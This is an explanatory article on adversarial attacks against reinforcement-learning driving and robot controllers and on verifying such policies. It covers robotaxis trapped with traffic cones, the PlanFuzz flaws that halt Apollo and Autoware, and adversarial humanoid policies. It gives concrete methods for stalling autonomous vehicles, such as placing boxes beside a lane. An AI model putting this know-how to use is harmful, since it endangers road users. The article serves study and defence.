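# Adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning in self-driving and robotics, and the difficulty of verifying policies against them

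## What a learned controller is, who can attack it, and what verification means

Deep reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a neural network as a controller. The network receives a description of its surroundings and returns an action. A training algorithm scores what follows and adjusts the network to make actions with good results more likely. Developers use the method for parts of self-driving systems and for robots that walk, fly or handle objects. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a controller fail, for instance by corrupting its sensor readings or by driving near it in a way that it handles badly. Verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that the controller meets a stated requirement under every condition in a stated range. Attacks are a large part of why people want such proofs, because a controller that does well in ordinary traffic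 can still have weaknesses that such traffic rarely exposes and a determined person can find.

### Learning to turn left

A car making an unprotected left turn has to cross oncoming traffic at a junction without a green arrow. Several times a second, its controller picks an *action*: wait, creep forward or go. The right choice depends on the *state* of the scene, which includes the car's position and speed, the oncoming vehicles, the lights and the lanes. After each action the scene changes, and the developer's scoring rule returns a number, the *reward*.

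The usual formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write as a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the car got there. A *policy* is the function that turns states into actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

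$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

In an invented example, the developer awards 10 points for completing the turn, deducts 100 for a collision and 0.2 for each second of waiting, and sets $\gamma$ to 0.99 per second. Going now, into a tight gap with a 2 per cent chance of a crash, is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. Waiting five seconds for a wide gap with a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash is worth about 8.4, so the better policy waits. If the wide gap is twenty seconds away, waiting is worth only about 4.4, and the better policy goes. Whether the policy takes the 2 per cent risk depends on the rewards and on the behaviour of the traffic, which other drivers control, rather than on any line of code that permits it.

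Real traffic has far too many states for anyone to work out these values by hand. Deep reinforcement learning therefore uses a neural network as the policy and improves it from simulated experience. *DriveZero* (2026), from the L3 team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describes a recent example in detail. Its driving policy, DriveRL, has 5.7 million adjustable parameters. Five times a second it receives the recent motion of up to 96 road users, up to 256 pieces of map with the traffic lights attached, the car's own motion, and two goal points along the route. It returns a probability distribution over two quantities, the rate of change of acceleration and the rate of change of the steering angle. During training the simulator draws actions at random from that distribution, so less likely actions also get tried. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then shifts the distribution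 towards actions that turned out better than expected. On the road, or in an evaluation, the car takes the most likely action.

The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} h_t & \text{if a serious safety event ends the run,} \\ g_t + \dfrac{q_{t,1}\, q_{t,2} \cdots q_{t,6}}{H} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The term $h_t$ is the penalty for such an event, and $g_t$ is a one-time bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$, each between 0 and 1, grade safety, compliance and comfort. They are multiplied together, so a zero on any of them reduces the quality reward for that step to zero. Each run lasts $H = 110$ steps, or 22 seconds. Xiaomi's team ran up to 196,608 simulated scenes in parallel on 96 GPUs, and training took about 21 hours. In the standard set-up, most of the surrounding vehicles followed a simple car-following rule and the pedestrians repeated recorded movements.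 None of them was trying to make the ego vehicle (the one under test) crash. The policy therefore performs well in the simulator's traffic, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle anyone who deliberately behaves differently.

The formal model simplifies by giving the policy the full state, whereas a real car has only an *observation* of it. For example, a van in the oncoming lane can hide a motorcycle, and the policy then has to act on readings that omit the motorcycle.

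### When the other drivers choose too

A Markov decision process treats the oncoming traffic like weather. It varies, perhaps at random, but it wants nothing. A *Markov game* gives the other participants actions and rewards of their own. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, use the two-player version, with an adversary $\alpha$ and a victim $\nu$, the policy under attack:

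$$M = \big(S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)\big).$$

The next state, given by $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$, now depends on both players' actions. At the junction, the oncoming driver may slow down as if to yield and then accelerate, so whether the turn is safe depends on what both drivers do.

A game like this is in general harder to solve than a decision process, but the attacker gets a shortcut. Suppose the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ stays fixed. Then its reactions are just another regularity of the environment, and the attacker can fold them into the dynamics:

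$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

With the victim fixed, the attacker is the only decision-maker in an ordinary Markov decision process, which it can solve with PPO or any other standard algorithm. The result is an *adversarial policy*, trained to make one particular victim fail. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption of a fixed victim by noting that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. Freezing prevents retraining from introducing new faults, but it also lets the attacker train against a victim that does not change.

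In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a victim that loses badly to a clumsy opponent has plainly made mistakes. Driving is different because road users mostly share an interest in not colliding. Gleave and colleagues observe that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative games of this kind, which is why they chose zero-sum games for their experiments. For example, if an oncoming driver never leaves a gap, a car that waits forever loses its turn, but no better policy could have avoided this except by forcing its way through. Before a successful attack on a driving policy counts as evidence of a defect, we therefore need to check whether any reasonable driver could have done better in the same situation.

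### Three routes of attack, and the access each needs

An *observation attack* alters the readings that the victim receives. For example, an oncoming car 60 metres from the junction and travelling at 15 metres per second will arrive in four seconds. If the attacker changes the reported speed to 12, the policy acts as though it had five seconds, which may change its decision from "wait" to "go". Researchers usually limit the attacker to small changes, for instance by allowing each reading to change by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker needs access to the data between sensor and policy, or a physical way to deceive the sensor. To choose the most harmful small change, the attacker must also know the network's weights or query it enough times to learn how its outputs respond.

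Gleave and colleagues doubt that many attackers have such access. Pedestrians and other drivers can change what a car's camera records only by moving about in the world, so they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. This objection is fair if observation attacks are meant to model real attackers, but weaker if they are used as a stress test. Dirt, glare and faulty sensors also corrupt readings, and a policy that fails under a tiny worst-case error has little margin for natural ones.

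An attacker who tampers with training, by contrast, plants the weakness before the policy drives. This requires access to the developer's simulator, reward code or training data, or to an outside source of that data.

The remaining route is to behave adversarially in the shared environment. This leaves the victim's software and sensors alone, and every reading the victim receives is true. The attacker needs a physical presence in the scene, such as a car, a robot or their own body, and some way of learning how the victim reacts. In the threat model of Gleave and colleagues (their assumptions about what an attacker can do, knows and wants), the adversary sees the victim's actions but not its weights, which is called black-box access. The model also assumes this access is unlimited. That is a large assumption, because training an adversary takes a great many encounters, and on a public road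 each one takes time and risks a crash. In practice, an attacker using reinforcement learning will want a copy of the policy to run in simulation. People can find cruder weaknesses without any training, though, as pedestrians and drivers have done with the caution of robotaxis.

### Testing and proof

*Testing* runs the system on chosen cases. It can show that a failure exists, but a passed test supports only a statistical guess about the cases that were not run. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dashboard that the company prepared for European approval of its driver-assistance software, lists over 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities with no safety-critical event. If those tests were independent random draws from the situations the cars will meet, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1.3 events per 100,000 (three divided by the number of tests). That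 bound does not hold against an adversary, who searches for the one pattern of approach that confuses the car instead of drawing at random. Once a person knows how to produce a failure at will, it matters little that ordinary traffic produces it only once in ten million encounters.

*Verification* means proving a property of a policy for a whole set of inputs instead of testing a sample. The user specifies the set of inputs to consider, $\mathcal{X}$, and the set of unsafe outputs, $\mathcal{Y}$. In this notation, from Marzari and colleagues, a policy $f$ violates the property exactly when some $x \in \mathcal{X}$ gives $f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

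A *step-wise property* concerns a single decision. For example, the policy never outputs "go" when an oncoming car is 20 metres away and every sensor reading is off by at most 5 per cent. A *closed-loop property* concerns everything that can happen as the policy and its surroundings interact. One such property is that the car never collides, whatever its starting position in a stated set and however the oncoming driver brakes or accelerates within stated limits.

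Verifying each step separately does not establish that the closed loop is safe. Creeping forward by 20 centimetres is harmless at almost any moment of a left turn, and a verifier could certify each such decision. But fifteen of them in a row move the front of the car three metres forward, into the path of oncoming traffic. Marzari and colleagues make the general point that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate.

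Closed-loop proofs are harder to get. They need a mathematical model of the surroundings as well as of the network, and they hold only to the extent that the model is accurate. For a fixed policy in a known, deterministic environment, the proof must show that for every starting state $s_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0$ and every time $t \geq 0$, the state $s_t$ is outside the unsafe set. Verifiers usually replace the exact set of reachable states with a larger set that is easier to compute, and Marzari and colleagues note that this overestimate grows with the length of time considered. After enough steps, the larger set may include a collision that no real trajectory leads to, and the proof then fails even though the system is safe.

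The two kinds of property roughly correspond to the attacks on a finished policy. A step-wise proof over a small region of sensor readings rules out every observation attack of that size on that one decision. It does not cover an oncoming driver who feints, because the sensor readings are then accurate and the harm comes from the sequence of events. Ruling out the feint requires a closed-loop proof that holds for every sequence of actions the other driver could take. Marzari and colleagues extend their definitions to several learning agents that cooperate as a team. They write that strategic opponents change both the meaning of the problem and its difficulty, and they leave that case among the open challenges.

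### Where deep reinforcement learning is in use at the end of 2026

The best-known results in robotics come from laboratories. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues trained controllers for the four-legged robot ANYmal in simulation, then ran them on the real robot, and OpenAI trained a robotic hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that a drone flown by a learned controller had beaten human champions in races. These results show that policies trained in simulation can control physical robots that walk, fly and grasp, but they don't show how many commercial robots depend on such policies.

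*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation, or copying recorded human driving, as the dominant way to train "end-to-end" models, which use one learned system to turn sensor input into a planned path. Human recordings contain few blunders, so a model that drifts into an unusual position has few examples to copy. Reinforcement learning either follows imitation, as a stage researchers call post-training, or replaces it.

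Replacing imitation altogether is so far mainly a research programme. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy entirely in simulation, over 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, by *self-play*, in which the policy shares the road with copies of itself. Doing the same directly from camera images takes a great deal of computation, because every simulated step requires a pass through a large network. Rowe and colleagues therefore train a small "teacher" by reinforcement learning on a simplified description of the scene, and then train a camera-based "student" to copy it. Xiaomi's team trains its camera-based planner in a similar way. According to *DriveZero*, the team put the teacher, DriveRL, on the road rather than the student, and it controlled "a small fleet of vehicles" in real traffic. This version of DriveRL was trained with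 self-play and used separate modules for detecting objects and mapping the road.

The evidence about production systems is mostly what companies choose to announce. Tesla is fairly explicit that it uses reinforcement learning. *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (Tesla North, 2026) reports that the April 2026 release notes for version 14.3 of FSD (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance software, list an upgrade to the reinforcement learning stage of training. *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update* (TeslaMagz) has a fuller copy of the notes, which mentions extra rewards for "proactive safety" in connection with small animals and training on hard traffic-light examples from customers' cars. The notes for version 14.3.7 in August still listed the upgraded stage, according to *Version 2026.21.5* (Tessie, 2026). However, Tesla tells European regulators that its network learns to "imitate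 high quality and safe driving from humans". Both accounts would be accurate if Tesla trains by imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards, but that is an inference. The release notes do not include the algorithm, the reward function or how much each stage contributes to the final behaviour.

*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that version 15 reached its first customers on 21 November 2026 and that the driver must still watch the road at all times. In notes published in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla credits a new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images, with a 25-fold improvement in "critical interventions". Tesla has not defined the term or the baseline. Its humanoid robot, Optimus, uses the same encoder, but this does not show how Tesla trains the robot's movements. An attacker may have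 to treat each release as a new target, because a manoeuvre that worked against version 14.3 might not work against version 15.

Waymo, which runs driverless robotaxis, states in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it trains its driving model with reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarding and penalizing the model's actions. It does not disclose the algorithm, the reward or how much of the training is reinforcement learning. Anyone who wants to apply a laboratory attack to a Waymo car therefore has to guess how similar the car's policy is to the one attacked in the laboratory.

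Momenta, a Chinese supplier of driver-assistance software, goes further, claiming that its R6 model is the first end-to-end reinforcement learning model in China to reach mass production. It says it simulates situations such as unprotected left turns. In April 2026, Momenta (2026) announced mass production of a successor, R7. The Internet Info Agency (2026) put the number of production vehicles with Momenta systems above 800,000, but that figure covers all the company's products, not just those that use a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

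Several developers use a separate system to check what a learned policy proposes before the vehicle acts on it. Mobileye (2018), an Israeli supplier, described a test fleet in which software trained by reinforcement learning proposed actions and a separate system approved or rejected them. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that the company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, has more recently presented a decision-making layer built on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which the system learns how one driver's decision affects the others. Plus (2026), which makes software for self-driving trucks, trains through self-play and screens candidate paths with collision checks and other fixed constraints before the truck follows one. Waymo also has an onboard layer that validates the paths its model generates.

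With a layer of this kind, an adversary who tricks the network into proposing a dangerous turn still has to get the proposal past the check, so published attacks on policies alone may overstate the danger to a complete vehicle. The check helps much less against someone who only wants the car to stop. If every way forward looks unsafe, the layer rejects them all, as designed, and the car stays where it is.

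## Robotaxis on public roads and people who exploit their caution

One man in Denver seems able to stop a robotaxi whenever he wants. Waymo opened its service there in September 2026, and by late November the police and the company had linked him to at least 30 attacks on its cars, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, which cites the New York Times. He stops his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, sets orange cones around it and throws eggs at it. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* adds that he sometimes leaves the cones in place. One passenger told the Times that he was "more shocked than scared" during an attack.

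The police have not named the man, and his motive is unknown. The Corolla's registered owner is a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing firm that competes with Waymo, which suggests a grievance but does not prove one. Waymo asked the police to pursue seven of the cases, but the district attorney's office declined to bring charges, calling the attacks a civil matter because they had done no damage. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesman for the office who says that it is now collecting evidence of damage and will look for a legal way to stop him. On 3 December, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) still reported no charge.

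The trick is older than the Denver service. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, describes a video posted by the protest group Safe Street Rebel, which showed that a traffic cone on the hood would disable a robotaxi. Prosecutors allege that in July 2025 a man in San Francisco jumped onto the hood of a Waymo and put a cone on its sensors. San Francisco District Attorney's *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES* (2025) lists four counts of vandalism against him, for this and other incidents in which he allegedly broke parts of the cars. Vandalism charges concern damage, so they do not cover someone who only makes a car stop.

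People can stop a robotaxi without using a traffic cone. In January 2026, an attacker in San Francisco trapped passengers in a Waymo for about six minutes because the car would not move with a person close by.

### Why the car stays put

Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, describes the cone trick as the abuse of a safety feature, because the software treats a cone as a construction hazard that it must not pass. Tangermann also mentions cones that obstruct the cameras. A cone on top of a sensor is a crude observation attack because it hides part of the scene, whereas a cone on the road leaves the sensor readings accurate and exploits the car's response to them. Both explanations come from journalists, and Waymo may have a more complicated one.

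The case of the person standing close by is easier to analyse. Let $p$ be the probability that moving off injures someone, $L$ the loss if that happens, and $D$ the loss from waiting a few more seconds. Ignoring everything else, the car should move only when

$$pL < D, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{D}{L}.$$

If the developer counts an injury as a million times worse than a few seconds' delay, the car must wait until the risk of injury falls below one in a million. Someone leaning on the bumper can keep the risk above that level for as long as they like. Each decision to wait is correct, but together these decisions keep the car stopped for six minutes, as the attacker wants.

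A proof that the car never hits anyone would not expose this weakness, because a car that never moves would also meet that requirement. The developer would need a second requirement, that the car eventually moves again when it safely can, and would have to decide what "safely can" means with a hostile person at the bumper. A human taxi driver might not do much better at that moment, and the Corolla in Denver would block a human too. But a driver can get out and move the cones, and an attacker has to consider how an angry driver might react.

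### The incentive to step in front

Millard-Ball (2016) predicted in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that people would take advantage of cautious cars. His post summarises an academic article, *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), which models a car and a pedestrian meeting at a crossing as a game of chicken. In the classic game, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, each side would like the other to give way, and both lose badly if neither does, though the pedestrian has far more to lose. Pedestrians usually wait, even where they have the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone.

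To put invented numbers on this, say that crossing at once is worth 1 to the pedestrian, being hit costs 100,000, and waiting is worth nothing. If the driver fails to yield with probability $q$, crossing pays when

$$(1-q) \cdot 1 - q \cdot 100{,}000 > 0,$$

or when $q$ is below about 1 in 100,000. Few people would trust a human stranger that far. A robotaxi is sober, attentive and law-abiding, and the pedestrian knows it, so $q$ may well fall below the line, provided that the car has room to brake. Chicken has two stable outcomes, one in which the car yields and one in which the pedestrian does. A car that is certain to yield settles the matter in the pedestrian's favour before the game begins.

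Millard-Ball extends the argument to cyclists, who could ride in the middle of the lane, and to other autonomous cars, which could cut in because the car behind will brake. He therefore expects autonomous cars to be slow in dense city centres. Cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalkers, or they could accept the change and give more streets to pedestrians.

The Denver attacks fit this model only in part, because the attacker does not want to cross the road. But as in the model, he risks little. A human driver deters attackers, if only because nobody knows what he will do. Without a driver, deterrence is left to the courts, and Denver prosecutors have so far declined to prosecute the man, although the cars' cameras recorded him repeatedly.

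It is hard to tell whether such behaviour is spreading. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week across all its cities, and 30 attacks by one man are very few by comparison. But the reports include only incidents dramatic enough for someone to record. The model predicts that pedestrians will step out early because the approaching car is a Waymo, and that behaviour leaves no police report.

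### Planners that stop for harmless objects

The man in Denver blocks the car's path with his obstacles. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could also stop a car with objects that block nothing. They studied the behavioural planner, the part of the driving software that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes. Their attacker may use only ordinary things that a normal driver would not stop for, such as a cardboard box beside the road, a parked bicycle, or a car keeping to its own lane. An obstacle directly in front of the car does not count, because the car should stop for it.

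PlanFuzz is a tool that automatically searches for situations in which a self-driving car stops needlessly. To define a needless stop, its developers wrote a *planning invariant* for each driving situation, a rule about what the planner should do when the surrounding objects meet certain conditions. For example, if every stationary object is outside the lane and no other road user is heading into it, the car should keep going. PlanFuzz scatters objects around the car, moves any that violate the conditions to the nearest permitted spot, and runs the planner. It then measures how close the program came to the line of code that orders a stop. A genetic algorithm keeps the arrangements that came closest to that line, then recombines and alters them until one makes the planner stop.

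Wan and colleagues ran PlanFuzz on three open-source driving planners, two from versions of Baidu's Apollo and one from Autoware. They found nine flaws. Seven can leave the car stopped permanently, one can prevent a lane change that the car needs to reach its destination, and one causes an emergency stop.

The simplest flaw comes down to a subtraction. Apollo 5.0 keeps 0.4 metres clear of any stationary object on either side. The narrowest urban lanes are 2.7 metres wide. If an attacker puts a box just outside each edge of the lane, the planner calculates the free width as

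$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ metres}.$$

Apollo treats the car as 2.11 metres wide, so it classifies an empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, it then stops permanently. Autoware uses a margin of 1.2 metres, so the attack works in lanes up to 4.35 metres wide. In a simulation of the whole Autoware system, the car halted about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car by hand between a box and a rubbish bin in a car park and fed the recorded sensor data to the planner, which output a decision to stop in every frame. Because the planner was not controlling the car, this test confirms only the decision.

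Apollo also has a flaw at junctions with stop signs on all sides, where it waits for everyone who arrived before it. It counts bicycles up to 5 metres from the centre of a lane as waiting traffic, so two bicycles parked off the road kept the car stopped at an empty junction despite its time limits.

PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw when it started from scenes that had already led to one. Random placement under the same rules, without guidance from the code, took about four and a half times as long but still found all nine, so these weaknesses are not very hard to find. A general-purpose testing tool with no information about roads found none of them in 24 hours, which suggests that the useful step was defining a needless stop.

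Both Apollo and Autoware use hand-written rules to make these decisions, so a car can be too cautious without a learned policy. Wan and colleagues attribute one flaw to a probable programming error and the other eight to cautious margins or cautious guesses about what others intend to do. With hand-written rules, an engineer can at least find the line of code that sets a margin at 0.4 metres. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could have a similar margin spread across millions of weights, and PlanFuzz's measure of distance through the code would be of little use. Wan and colleagues suggest instead using the network's gradients, which measure how fast its output changes as the objects move, but they did not try it.

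They also describe an earlier video in which cones held up a Waymo for more than ten minutes, although the cones did not block the road. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspect that the planner was at fault, but could not confirm this. The car called remote operators twice, and their help made things worse. Remote help would be the natural response to the Denver attacks, but this one case suggests that it does not always work quickly.

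### Cars that did not stop for cones

On freeways, Waymo's cars have had the opposite problem of too little caution. On 18 May 2026, seven of them drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo suspended its freeway rides and in June recalled all 3,871 vehicles in its fleet. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that during a ride in May the car passed construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, "and it sped up" (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

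Freeway rides resumed in July with updated software. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order has no end date, and Waymo must show that its corrections work before the department will lift it. The company said the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

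Nobody attacked these cars. The cones and patrol cars were real warnings that the cars should have obeyed. According to the recall filing, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, the cars may have failed to recognise the work zone or erred by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, a car could have detected the cones but driven past them because its software gave priority to avoiding another hazard.

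### Would a bolder car make more of these mistakes?

Waymo could make its cars harder to trap by making them more likely to drive past a cone, but this would probably also send more of them into real work zones. That is an inference, since none of the incidents tests it directly. As an invented example, suppose the fleet meets 10,000 real closures for every fake one, and an update lets the cars escape half of the fakes but makes them misjudge one real closure in a thousand. The fleet would then drive into 20 real work zones for each trap a car escapes. Real closures surely outnumber fake ones by a wide margin, and a mistake at a real one can kill a road worker. Wan and colleagues similarly note that developers may have already tuned the margins in Apollo and Autoware for safety, so shrinking them could make the cars less safe.

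Conversely, if Waymo fixes its freeway problem by giving cones more weight everywhere, a ring of cones on a Denver street will trap its cars more reliably.

The trade-off between the two errors is not fixed, though, because better recognition of work zones would reduce both. The software could also treat cones differently at 10 kilometres an hour and at 100, much as Wan and colleagues propose safety margins that vary with speed. A stationary car whose sensors have just recorded a man taking cones out of a Corolla has information that a car arriving at a closed lane lacks. An attacker could make this information less useful by wearing a reflective vest, since real road crews also take cones out of vehicles and set them down by hand. Better recognition helps very little when a person stands at the bumper, because the car has already recognised the person correctly.

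### What caused the failures, and how they compare with Waymo's record

Nobody has established that a policy trained by reinforcement learning caused any of these incidents. Waymo uses reinforcement learning in training, but the recall filing describes only what the cars did, not which part of the software was responsible. A car might refuse to pass a cone because of its learned driving model, a separate layer that checks the model's plans, or a fixed rule about construction zones. The examples from Apollo and Autoware show that fixed rules alone can produce the same behaviour. Waymo would have to replay the incidents from its logs to find out which component made the cars stop or go.

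The Denver attacker needed neither a copy of the policy nor any training, and his method apparently still worked after two months. His failure rate is unknown because the reports include only the attacks Waymo learned about.

After the Denver attacks, Waymo spokesman Dan Mahoney said that "vandalism of any kind is unacceptable" and that the company works with the police. In disputes about safety, Waymo cites its crash record. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 18 November 2026) reports the company's claim that it has 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries. A year earlier, Waymo claimed 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). These comparisons are Waymo's own. An independent analysis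 of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

A car boxed in by cones does not crash, so the Denver attacks could continue every night without changing any of these figures. Measuring obstruction would require a different statistic, such as the minutes passengers spend stuck per thousand trips.

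## Simulated humanoid robots beaten by an opponent that falls down

An attacker who can play against the victim as often as they like can use a training algorithm to search for weaknesses, instead of finding them by hand as the man in Denver did with Waymo's cars. Gleave and colleagues did this with simulated humanoid robots. In one of their games, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker stops the runner in 47 per cent of games, while a blocker trained specifically to beat this runner stops it in 86 per cent. The specially trained blocker never stands up. It drops into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner falls over without touching it.

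### Four games and their players

Trapit Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI built the games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner wins by reaching a finish line, and otherwise the blocker wins. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by staying upright after the other falls. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged bodies called Ants. In Bansal's version of sumo, the game was a tie if a player fell before any contact. Gleave and colleagues dropped that rule, so an attacker can win without touching its opponent.

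At every time step, a player's policy receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, along with the positions of its opponent's joints. The runner's network receives the blocker's pose as a list of numbers rather than a camera image, and the blocker can change those numbers by moving an arm.

Bansal's group had trained the victims by self-play, each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Self-play in a zero-sum game should produce robust policies, because the training opponent gains only when the victim loses. The group had released three or four victims for most games but only one runner for You Shall Not Pass, so the 86 per cent figure applies to only one policy.

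### Freezing the victim

Freezing the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$, as described earlier, leaves the attacker with an ordinary Markov decision process. Each victim action $a_\nu$ then has a fixed probability in each state, so averaging over these actions gives the probability that the attacker's own action $a_\alpha$ leads to the next state $s'$:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

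For joint forces, which vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral. As an invented example, suppose that when the blocker lies down, the runner lunges with probability 0.7 and falls in 90 per cent of its lunges. Otherwise it steps carefully and falls in 20 per cent of cases. For the attacker, lying down is then an action that makes the runner fall with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the runner were still learning, the 0.7 would change during the attacker's training, and an action that had worked earlier might stop working.

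The attacker's reward incorporates the victim in the same way, and training searches for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ with the highest expected discounted total of that reward. The attacker has only black-box access to the victim, so it cannot calculate $T_\alpha$ from the formula and has to learn by playing. Gleave and colleagues trained it for 20 million time steps with PPO, the same algorithm that had trained the victims. This was less than 3 per cent of the victims' own training and took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie, and nothing in that reward encouraged it to lie down.

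### How often the attackers won

For each victim, the researchers trained five attackers from different random starting points and kept the best. The attackers in Kick and Defend also won without standing up. In sumo, an attacker that falls over loses at once, so training produced a policy that kneels stably in the centre of the arena. One sumo victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle the kneeling attacker. Against the other two victims, the kneeling attackers won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than ordinary opponents had won.

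Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behaviour would beat the victims, perhaps because they had never met an opponent on the ground. They ran the victims against an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move. These opponents won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so strangeness alone was not enough there, and the attacker needed the particular poses that its training had found. In Kick and Defend, the same opponents won as many as 30 to 50 per cent of games, so a high win rate in that game is weaker evidence of a clever attack.

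### Blindfolding the runner

A blocker on the ground might still win by getting in the way. To separate physical obstruction from the effect of observing the blocker, the researchers "masked" the runner by replacing its readings of the blocker's position with constant values typical of the start of a game. They left the rest of the policy unchanged.

| Blocker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass | Normal blocker | Attacker |
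|---|---|---|
| Runner receives the blocker's position | 47% | 86% |
| Runner is masked | 78% | 1% |

As expected, masking the opponent's pose from the runner makes it do worse against a normal blocker. Against the attacker, however, masking raises the win rate of a runner that usually loses to 99 per cent. If the attacker had been winning by obstruction, it would have done at least as well against a runner that couldn't see it, so it must have been winning through the runner's observations of its pose. Those observations were all accurate, but the attack has the same effect as an observation attack, which tampers with them, and requires no access to the data.

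The four results also form a circle. The attacker beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the attacker. As in rock, paper, scissors, the players can't be ranked from strongest to weakest. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, suggests that this may be why the victims were vulnerable after self-play, which relies on the assumption that a policy that beats its predecessors has become better overall.

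### Bodies with more joints

Gleave and colleagues suspected that an opponent's pose disrupts the victim more when it makes up more of the victim's input. The positions of a humanoid opponent's joints take up 24 numbers in the victim's observation, and those of a four-legged Ant take up 15. As they had predicted, the attack did much worse in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, and this alone could protect it from an opponent that wins by making its victim fall.

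*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) offers a cleaner test of whether extra inputs help an attacker. In its game Simple Push, two players move around a plane, and only one of them knows which of two landmarks is the real target. The attack failed in the basic game. The researchers then let each player send the other a meaningless signal from a fixed set at every step. The signals had no effect on movement or reward, so a perfect player would ignore them, but they gave the attacker something to manipulate. The attack worked with 50 or more possible signals but not with fewer than 25.

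Gleave and colleagues also examined the victims' networks. They recorded the outputs of the hidden layers, 128 numbers per time step, during games against a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to them. Under this model, the activations that the attacker caused were the least probable. Those caused by the random opponent were only slightly more probable, yet the random opponent almost never won at You Shall Not Pass, so unusual activations do not explain the victims' losses.

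### Repairing the runner and attacking again

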